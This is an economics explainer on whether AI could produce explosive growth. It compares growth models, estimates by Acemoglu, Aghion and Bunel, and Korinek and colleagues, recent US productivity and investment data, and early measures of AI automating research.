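If the electricity available to data centres could double only every five years, but chips became twice as efficient every 18 months (Trammell and Korinek's figure for Moore's law), computing power could still grow by more than 80% a year. That would be slower than doubling every ten months, but fast enough for 30% growth if output followed computing power. On these assumptions, electricity would slow an acceleration rather than prevent it. However, a robot economy would also need steel, motors and factories, which don't become more efficient as quickly as chips do.

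In the long run, natural resources leave a lot of room for growth. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. If output grew 30% a year and energy efficiency stayed constant, energy use would take more than 30 years to reach that limit. Land could run out sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If built-up land had to grow as fast as output, 30% annual growth could last about 16 years.

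Natural resources now receive less than 5% of income, and Trammell and Korinek see no clear rise in that share. If they received exactly 5% and σ between resources and everything else were 1, growth would settle at

technical progress / 0.05

With technical progress of 1% a year, full automation would raise long-run growth from 1.5% to 20%, or to 10% if resources received 10% of income. Because land is scarce, growth would settle at a permanently higher rate instead of continuing to accelerate. If other inputs were poor substitutes for resources (σ below 1), nearly all income would eventually go to resources, and growth would depend on using them more efficiently.

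The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls reports like Erdil and Besiroglu's "useful as thought experiments but limited methodologically". Solow objected that the AK economy requires output to be exactly proportional to capital, but this matters less once AI also does research. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth then explodes if doubling all the inputs people can produce, including AI workers, raises output by at least 60%. Their result holds even with today's estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find.

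They also try to estimate the chance of an unexpected bottleneck. Growth rose about 30-fold after the invention of farming before one new bottleneck appeared, when richer societies stopped having more children. This suggests a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth rises tenfold again. The estimate rests on a single case, so we can conclude little more from it than that surprises are possible.

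Whether companies can build fast enough is harder to judge. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu points to the many countries that grew at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. China sustained growth of about 10% and peaked at around 15%. These cases show that a society can put up factories, power stations and cities at that speed. But these countries could copy existing technology, buy machines abroad and sell to foreign customers, which the world as a whole can't do.

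### Will people keep spending on what AI produces?

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion. They argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would need five conditions to hold at once:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People continue to spend a lot on the things that machines take over.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
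4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

Moll has also put $40,000 on a related claim in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

The fifth condition isn't strictly necessary. With A at 1, an AK economy grows by 16% a year without technical progress. But at today's investment rate and a less optimistic A of 0.5, growth stays at 5.5% unless technology improves. The fourth condition matters most if incidents destroy or disable machines. Losing the same 5% of output every year lowers the level of output once, while losing an additional 5% of all machines every year cuts an AK economy's growth by five percentage points.

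The second condition follows from how statisticians calculate growth. They weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. Suppose AI raises the output of half the economy by 30% a year, and the other half grows by 1%. Total growth starts at about 16%. If σ is 0.5, the automated products become so cheap that their share of spending shrinks, and growth falls to 3% after ten years and 1% after 20. If σ is 2, people shift their spending towards the automated products, and growth rises to 24% after ten years and 28% after 20.

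*On not feeling the AGI* quotes an example from Benjamin Jones. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. Corn is now much cheaper, but the effect on GDP is modest because people spend so little on corn.

Spending could move to what Moll and Imas call relational goods, which people value partly because a person provides them. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, lists this "relational sector" as the first candidate for what stays scarce. Trammell and Korinek cite a similar list by Korinek that includes childcare, sport, religious services and human oversight of AI. They add that spending on horses and sailboats never fell to zero after cars and motorboats replaced them. We can't work out from economic theory how much people will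 pay for human services when everything else is cheap.

Erdil and Besiroglu think this preference for human work is very unlikely to prevent 30% growth. If people insisted on human work for 25% of tasks and σ were one third, output could still rise eightfold. With 10% of tasks and σ at 0.7, which they find more realistic, it could rise about 2,000-fold. Either boost would happen only once, but it would be large enough to sustain many years of very fast growth.

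Both results assume that displaced workers move into the human services and do them equally well. If they don't, output in the first case only doubles. Spread over ten years, a doubling adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth, while an eightfold rise adds 23. So if retraining people is hard, the preference for human services could keep growth below 30%. Added to 3% growth from other sources, the smaller boost would still briefly reach Moll and Imas's 10% threshold.

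### Who would buy the output?

Moll and Imas stress that AI differs from adding a million workers to the economy, because new workers spend their wages, whereas an AI system's income goes to its owner. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, who eat fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing, then the harvest. This leaves the workers with no income, and each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Total demand is 200 units, although the machines could produce 10,000.

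In Imas's numerical example, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Workers spend 90 cents of every extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Spending that doesn't depend on income rises only from 38 to 40, because people already have most of what they want. GDP falls from 100 to 52 if nobody invests the owners' savings. With investment included, it would have to take up more than half of output to prevent a slump. Imas considers that unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear.

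But very fast growth requires investing half of output. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios with full automation, people invest 56% of output. A shift of income from workers who spend to owners who save could therefore help growth, as long as the owners build more machines. They have reason to build them only if someone will eventually want what the machines make. That condition fails in Trammell and Korinek's exception, in which people stop wanting more as they get richer.

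History gives some support both to the view that weak demand will limit growth and to the view that it won't. The real price of artificial light has fallen 40,000-fold since 1800, and nobody uses 40,000 times as much light as a result. But people spent the savings on air conditioning, foreign travel and video games. Imas expects AI to create new products too, and thinks governments would step in before GDP shrank, for example with a fund that gives everyone a share of the income from capital. Imas concludes that weak demand could slow growth but probably won't reverse it.

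*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, which Imas also discusses, describes a slower version of the problem. In the model, young people save out of their wages, and these savings pay for the next generation's capital. If automation lowers wages, they save less, so the capital stock can shrink even while technology improves. Here too, the outcome depends on who owns the machines and what they do with the income.

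### What GDP might miss

An acceleration could also happen without appearing fully in GDP. An IMF essay (2026) argues that the statistics currently overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count the huge spending on equipment, and understate its wider effect, because they miss productivity gains elsewhere. Companies also often record the cost of training a model as a running expense, although the model remains useful afterwards. They treated the cost of redesigning their processes in much the same way when computers arrived.

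New products cause a deeper problem. Trammell points out in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians can compare this year's corn with last year's, but a new medicine has no earlier quantity or price to compare. They measure growth from one year to the next using products available in both, so real GDP misses much of the benefit of the medicine's introduction.

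Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such errors could hide explosive growth. Later revisions of GDP in rich countries don't systematically raise the first estimates, and one study they cite found that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. The revisions are weak evidence, because a revised figure can miss the same new products as the first one. The study is better evidence, although the error from leaving out free websites may be a poor guide to the error from undercounting cures for major diseases.

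They also argue that other measures matter besides GDP. If people kept spending most of their income on services provided by humans, GDP could grow slowly while chip production, energy use or military power grew explosively.

### Delay or prevention?

Erdil and Besiroglu rate nine reasons why AI that can do most human work might never produce 30% annual growth this century. The last column adds how each reason would affect growth if it were correct.

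| Objection | Chance that it blocks 30% growth | Effect if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Delay, or a limit if the law reserves essential tasks for people |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Unlikely | Delay while people build; eventually a limit |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | Delay |
| AI that doesn't reliably do what people want | Unlikely | Delay until someone solves the problem |
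| Errors in GDP | Unlikely | Hides growth |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | Growth may be fast but stop accelerating |
| Preference for human-made goods | Very unlikely | A limit, perhaps at a far higher level of output |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | Very unlikely | A reason for doubt, but no mechanism |
| Limits set by physics | Very unlikely | A distant limit |

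The list omits weak demand, which would delay an acceleration if governments or new products could restore spending, but prevent one if people really wanted nothing more.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the rules for nuclear power. Governments would have strong economic and military reasons to use AI, so any agreement to hold back would be only partly effective. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted the export of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints. Better software would also make powerful AI cheaper to train and therefore harder for governments to control.

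The English example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad. It is less relevant to rules about who may treat a patient or decide a court case, which a country can enforce at home for a long time. If such tasks are essential and σ is low, a few of these rules could hold back the whole economy even without a ban on AI. But countries with these rules would face competition from countries without them, so regulation is more likely to delay growth than to prevent it permanently.

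None of the objections seems likely to be right on its own, but Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50% if AI can do nearly all work. Five independent objections, each with a 13% chance of being right, would be enough to halve that chance. Erdil and Besiroglu note, however, that the objections aren't independent. If very capable AI is generally good at finding ways around problems, it will probably get around several of these objections.

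Even a long delay leaves room for a lot of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of output rising 10,000-fold over 80 years, or 12% a year, which they don't count as explosive. Moll and Imas would call that double-digit growth, but their claim covers only the next 10 to 15 years, and they explicitly leave open what the economy might look like in 2080. Both pairs could therefore be right if power stations, factories and retraining take a few decades.

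## How large a boost do economists calculate for the coming years?

Most published estimates of AI's effect over the next decade don't come from simulating an economy. They come from multiplying a few numbers together, on the strength of a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Applied to AI, it gives

TFP gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If firms spend 5% of GDP on bookkeeping and AI makes it 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 1% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 1%. Hulten's theorem, which gives this result, is popular because it requires so little information. If markets work reasonably well, it doesn't matter which industries buy the bookkeeping, how well other tasks substitute for it, or whether AI replaces the bookkeepers or helps them work faster. But the theorem is exact only for small changes. A large fall in costs also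 changes how much is spent on each task, so the original 5% share no longer gives the right answer.

### One formula, two answers

The best-known application is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, estimates the share affected and the cost saving from two numbers each:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

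About 20% of US GDP comes from tasks that AI could do or speed up. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27%, but labour makes up only 53.5% of their total cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years, or just under 0.07 percentage points a year.

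Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and get a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the two calculations side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of that where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
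| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 10 |

The exposed share matters most. Replacing only that number triples Acemoglu's ten-year gain to 2.0%. Replacing only the profitable share raises the gain to 1.4%, and replacing only the cost saving raises it to 1.0%. Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year when they use the lowest and highest values they find in the literature.

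Acemoglu's 20% comes from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu counts a task only if AI could do at least 90% of it. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, attributes this to how Acemoglu read the scores. Eloundou and colleagues scored a task 0.5 if AI could do between 50% and 90% of it, but Acemoglu took 0.5 to mean 50%, which was too little to count. Including these tasks roughly doubles the exposed share, to 40%.

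Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. It is a share of tasks, which they assume is similar to the share of GDP. For the AI systems these studies covered, 40% looks easier to defend than 20% or 60%. The right number has probably risen since, because AI can now do much more.

Acemoglu's figure looks weakest in its estimate that 23% of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of installing AI with the wages it would save at the prices of the time. Using it in a ten-year forecast implies that AI won't get any cheaper. Aghion and Bunel raise the share to 50% by assuming that computing costs fall by 22% a year. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80%.

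Newer evidence on the cost saving is closer to Acemoglu's figure. Arnon lists seven trials of AI in jobs such as programming, customer service and consulting, and puts the average gain at around 25%. But most of these trials tested AI as an assistant, and a system that does the whole task could save far more. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate, based on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, which implies that people get about five times as much done with AI. The average gain across all exposed tasks is presumably lower, since people tend to give AI the tasks it is good at. A fivefold gain across all these tasks would cut their labour costs by 80% and double Aghion and Bunel's estimate to about 1.4 points a year.

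Aghion and Bunel also estimate the boost by comparing AI with earlier technologies, which requires none of these inputs. US productivity growth was 0.8 percentage points a year higher during the computer boom than in the decade before, and European growth was 1.3 points higher in the 1920s, when factories were switching to electricity. If AI turns out to be as important as one of those technologies, it should add about as much, but the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. In both cases, growth later fell below its pre-boom rate.

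### Why the formula always gives a plateau

The formula covers a fixed set of tasks, each of which gets cheaper once. After firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable, nothing in the calculation can raise productivity further. The ten-year period is only an assumption about how long adoption takes.

Better AI would make the boost larger, but growth would still return to its old rate. Aghion and Bunel's figures imply that output would rise by about half if AI did all the exposed work at no cost. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives the same gain for AI that is perfect at cognitive work when σ is 0.5.

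In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of an invention whose effect on growth ends once everyone has it. The microscope in the paper's subtitle stands for inventions that help researchers discover more. They call AI's effect on innovation "a crucial open question", and the formula leaves out this effect.

Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their estimate also leaves out the automation of research. They expect it to raise growth permanently but don't try to estimate by how much. The models of idea production justify a permanent increase only if AI keeps taking over more of the research. Aghion and Bunel also note that their estimate could be too high because a few large technology companies control the data and computing power that new AI firms need.

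The formula also leaves out the effects of workers changing jobs and firms buying more machines in response to AI. This is correct for small changes, because moving one worker between two jobs that pay the same adds nothing to total output, but not for large ones. If AI takes over much of office work, labour becomes more plentiful everywhere else, so machines earn a higher return and firms buy more of them. With labour's share of income at 60%, the extra investment would eventually turn even Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.66% into a rise in output of about 1.1%.

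### A boost that peaks in 2032

Arnon's projection for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, adds a timeline to the formula. It starts with 40% of GDP exposed to AI and keeps Acemoglu's 23% for the profitable share, so AI initially affects just under 10% of GDP. That figure rises to about 15% over two decades, and the labour cost saving rises from 25% to 40%. Arnon bases the speed of adoption on computers, the internet and cloud computing. Typically, 40% to 50% of workers used such a technology within ten years of its launch, and adoption slowed sharply after that.

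On this path, AI added 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025. The contribution rises to 0.09 points in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030, peaks at about 0.2 in 2032, and falls to 0.1 by the end of the 2030s. In 2035, TFP and GDP are 1.5% higher than they would be without AI. The gap grows to nearly 3% in 2055 and 3.7% in 2075.

A boost of slightly less than 0.04 percentage points a year is permanent and accounts for nearly all of the gain after 2055. It depends on Arnon's assumption that the industries most exposed to AI, such as software, would have faster productivity growth even without it and will make up a growing share of the economy. Under Baumol's cost disease, by contrast, fast-improving industries shrink as a share of spending. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the permanent effect could disappear or turn negative.

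Official bodies and their economists disagree almost as widely as the academics. The CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the CBO expects output to be 1% higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI, or 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. This gain only partly offsets slower growth in the workforce. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, according to Conversable Economist (2025).

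In a later paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, three of the same economists (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) calculate the gains separately for 65 US industries. They find that AI could raise annual growth by up to 0.9 percentage points, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. They note that such uneven gains could cause a Baumol effect. Even an extra 0.9 points a year would make the economy only about 9% larger after a decade than it would be without AI, which is less than it normally grows in five years.

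### Three scenarios for 2030

Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors go beyond the formula by adding workers who have to find new jobs, capital that responds to higher returns, and research. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published their paper in September 2026. Models by Korinek and Jones also appear in earlier sections.

Anthropic has an interest in how important people think AI will be, and some of the paper's data come from the use of its own model. The authors write that the views are their own. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios and don't say which is most likely, so nothing in the paper supports treating the middle one as a forecast.

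| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
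| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP growth per year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI could affect 14% of tasks, measured by how much people used Claude for them in late 2025, and people used AI for about a tenth of the work in those tasks. AI therefore took part in roughly 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share grows more than 20-fold in three and a half years, reaching 30% by the beginning of 2030. It grows almost ninefold in the substantial scenario and triples in the modest one.

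The model divides jobs into cognitive ones, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers, and all others, which AI doesn't affect. Tasks are weak links, with σ set at 0.5. When AI assists a worker, the worker gets more done. When AI replaces the worker, the income from that task goes to the owners of capital, however small the cost saving. This is why labour's share falls so far in the extreme scenario. Total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so capital receives almost all of the gain in GDP.

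The TFP gains are much smaller than the GDP gains. In the substantial scenario, Hulten's formula gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the productivity gain of 57% expressed as a logarithm. The full model gives 3.1%, so the formula is still accurate for TFP. Most of the 8.3% rise in GDP comes from additional capital, which the formula doesn't count. The MIT Stone Center calculates that the TFP gain averages 0.5 points a year, less than Aghion and Bunel's estimate. But adoption follows an S-curve, so most of the gain arrives late, and in the final year TFP grows 1.3 points faster than it would without AI. An average over a decade can hide a short period of very fast growth.

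In this model, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer. Research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so if GDP is 32% higher, research spending is too. Ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated. As a result, the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. If research spending stayed 32% higher, the stock would eventually be about 10% larger.

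The result has little bearing on AI that does research itself. In the model, new ideas don't improve AI, and the assumed productivity figures already include any gains from AI improving AI. Korinek and colleagues write that their model can't generate a singularity and that its innovation effects are probably a lower bound.

**Unemployment.** As AI takes over cognitive work, firms need fewer people for it at current wages. Each year, cognitive wages move only halfway to the level at which everyone would keep a job, so firms lay workers off. These workers can look for other kinds of work, but a software engineer needs time to become an electrician. In the modest scenario, searching outside one's own group of occupations is 17% as effective as searching within it, which fits data from 2010 to 2019. In the extreme scenario, it is 4% as effective, and 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Cognitive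 wages are then 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34% higher.

If wages adjusted immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6%, but their wages would be 42% lower. GDP would be 37% rather than 32% above its path without AI. Slow adjustment in the labour market therefore puts many people out of work but makes relatively little difference to the size of the boost.

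### Could the economy invest that much?

The assumption about capital matters more. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of using capital. If the capital stock rose by only 1%, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario would be 21% instead of 32%, and the average wage would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher.

Korinek and colleagues say that 3% is more than past saving rates would support over five years. They defend it by arguing that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two. But in the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 14% larger in 2030 than without AI. Because the model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output, building that much from mid-2026 onwards would take about 14% of GDP every year on top of normal investment.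 In the extreme scenario, where the capital stock is 56% larger, it would take around half of GDP every year.

By comparison, the five technology companies discussed in the previous section were on course to invest about 2.5% of US GDP in 2026, and not all of that is additional investment. So growth of 15% by 2030 is hard to believe, even if AI becomes as capable as the extreme scenario assumes, unless other countries pay for much of the equipment. The substantial scenario requires a smaller investment boom, but still one several times the size of the current one.

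The model leaves out other factors that would speed up or slow down growth. It has no robots, which could automate physical work. It also has no recessions or financial crises, and lost wages can't reduce demand in it. Brown (2026) adds in *How AI might reshape the economy* that the scenarios leave out political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres, and catastrophic risks from AI itself.

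### What growth in 2030 could reveal

Korinek told Brown that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities, its use and its productivity gains are increasing. The effect on GDP may take longer to see, because almost all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027, and a recession could hide the small difference before then. Differences in the scenarios' inputs should be easier to see. Long before the effect on GDP is clear, for example, a survey could show whether people use AI for 20% or 60% of the tasks it can do.

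But even if we knew which scenario the economy is in, we wouldn't know whether growth will keep accelerating. Growth is higher in 2030 than in 2026 in all three scenarios, because AI is spreading along an S-curve and the first half of an S-curve looks like an acceleration. The paper stops in 2030, mainly because it leaves out robots, but its equations can be extended to later years, with surprising results.

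| Year to January | Additional share of all work done with AI, substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 points | 10 points |
| 2030 | 5 points | 13 points |
| 2031 | 6 points | 12 points |
| 2033 | 8 points | 5 points |
| 2035 | 6 points | 1 point |

In the extreme scenario, the 15% growth that the paper reports comes in the year when AI spreads fastest. By 2035, people would be using AI for nearly all cognitive work, so it could hardly spread further. Growth would peak soon after 2030 and then fall for years. It could stay high only if something outside the model sustained it, such as robots that do physical work or AI that makes research much more productive.

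In the substantial scenario, AI would spread faster every year until about 2033. In 2030, one economy would be growing by 15% and another by 5%, but the faster-growing one would be closer to its plateau.

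## What do the data, forecasters and markets say so far?

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that pace output would double in under 17 years. But quarterly growth varies a lot. It was 2.2% in the second quarter and only 0.2% at the end of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The bureau's first estimate for the third quarter, published a month earlier, was 3.4%.

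Output per hour of work is a better guide to AI's effect, because it leaves out growth that comes from people working more. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives these growth rates for businesses outside farming:

| Period | Growth of output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
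| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

Output per hour is now about 5% higher than if it had kept growing by 1.5% a year after 2019. Growth has only returned to its long-run average, and it picked up too early for AI to explain most of the improvement. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and few companies used it seriously in its first year.

The Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues also find that AI's effects on aggregate productivity have been small so far, and think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

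The BLS release also shows output per hour in corporations outside finance rising by 5.0% over the year, which looks more like a boom. But these corporations make up much of the nonfarm business sector, where productivity rose by only 2.4%. If both figures are right, productivity in the rest of the sector must have stagnated or fallen. It seems more likely that at least one of the figures is inaccurate.

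### What the data centres add

Building data centres raises GDP whether or not the AI they run makes people more productive. Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. That is a larger share than telecom companies invested in their networks in the late 1990s.

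But much of the equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a US company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000. Statisticians subtract imports, so US GDP doesn't change.

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth can be very misleading if they ignore imports. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) links to a report that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added.

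Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how much the AI boom has raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that companies imported 75% of this, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP in domestic production. In the model, the extra spending also raises GDP by about 0.3% overall. Including the rise in AI stocks, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brings the estimate to 0.6%.

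Carollo and colleagues estimate that only about half of data-centre spending goes on imports. That would double the domestic part to 0.65% of GDP, although Furman thinks trade data point to an import share even higher than 75%. Either way, the effect is well under 1% of GDP, spread over more than two years.

Some of the boom also displaces other investment. The US economy was already close to full employment, so extra demand pushes up interest rates and makes houses and factories more expensive to build. Outside computers, communications equipment and data centres, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

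Spending on data centres would have to keep rising for growth to stay higher. If it levels off at 1.6% of GDP above trend, GDP in Furman's simulation is about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 and stays there. This is a one-off boost, and it would disappear if companies stopped building. Morgan Stanley expects the large cloud companies and their newer rivals to raise capital spending by 75% in 2027, to $1.66 trillion, but by only 7% in 2028. On that forecast, most of the contribution to growth would end within about a year, even with spending at a record high.

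A collapse would do more damage. In the Fed's model, reversing the whole boom, including the gains in AI stocks, would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the first year. The macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) most often expect the next recession to start in 2029 or later, and they consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause.

### What people gain by using AI

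More than 40% of American workers used AI at work by early 2026, but only about 10% used it daily, according to surveys that Carollo and colleagues cite. Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from 20% to 78%, depending on the question and the sample. Most firms that use AI use it in a few departments, such as IT or marketing, and relatively few use it in research and development.

With so little use, even large gains on individual tasks would hardly raise total productivity. Korinek and colleagues estimated that people used AI in about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If it made them 35% more productive in that work, TFP would be about 0.25% higher. That is smaller than the effect of a routine data revision. When BLS revised third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, it raised the level of productivity by 0.3%.

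Studies that find larger effects look at firms or industries, where the effect should be easier to detect. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms, who said AI had already raised productivity and expected larger gains, above all in finance and high-skill services. But the measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived, and seemed to come mostly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs.

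*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* also finds, in its main model, that AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. The results are less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread, which is a serious weakness because nobody knows exactly when each industry started using AI.

Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity but calls the signs "debatable and not large". That seems right. The Productivity J-curve could mean that the true gains are somewhat larger than measured, because firms are still reorganising their work, but no one knows how much larger.

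The clearest effect on jobs is among young people. In occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 16% relative to other workers, mostly because firms hired fewer young people, according to a study cited by Carollo and colleagues. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Danish data that found similar declines that weren't strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI.

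### Nordhaus's tests

Small effects today don't rule out an acceleration later, so the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of one in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, capital, especially computers, becomes a better and better substitute for labour. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100% as capital accumulates, and the economy increasingly resembles an AK economy, in which output is proportional to capital. Long before growth explodes, capital should grow faster than output, information technology should make up more of the capital stock, and productivity growth should speed up.

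Most of these signs were absent. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had risen, but slowly enough to suggest that any singularity was many decades away. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

The latest US data are more mixed. The last row of the table follows from the same model, in which more capital raises workers' pay by making them scarcer relative to machines.

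| Indicator | If a singularity were approaching | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Labour's share is 52.7%, the lowest since 1947 |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rises | Spending on it is rising fast |
| Other capital | Grows faster than output | Other private investment is falling as a share of GDP |
| Productivity growth | Keeps rising | 2.3% a year since 2019, compared with 2.2% since 1947 |
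| Growth of real hourly pay | Rises | 0.7% over the past year |

The most interesting change is the fall in labour's share to a record low. In the earlier example with σ = 1, φ = −2 and fully automated research, growth explodes once capital's share passes two thirds. If labour's share fell by one percentage point a year, capital's share would reach that threshold in about 19 years. But labour's share also falls during a one-off burst of automation, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to automation. Over the past year, profits per unit of output rose by 18.7% at corporations outside finance, and higher prices may explain part of that rise.

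The tests can also miss an acceleration. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, growth speeds up for 150 years while capital's share stays constant. Nordhaus's tests apply to an economy in which machines gradually replace people in production. An acceleration that started in AI research might not affect any of these indicators until it was well under way.

### Is AI automating research?

Measures of AI research are changing much faster than any economic statistic. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). In March 2025, AI could do tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. The best public models can now do tasks that take up to 27 hours. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumed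 a longer doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) in its estimate of how fast AI is taking over research tasks.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models.

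If Claude led none of the work in February and 26% in August, the share led by people shrank by about a quarter in six months, or roughly 45% a year. Anthropic's figures are therefore close to the rate needed in the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and software doubling every eight months, where AI has to take over about 40% of the remaining research tasks each year to keep progress from slowing down. But leading a project under supervision is different from doing it without people. If every project still needs a person to choose its goal and check the result, those tasks remain weak links, however many projects Claude leads.

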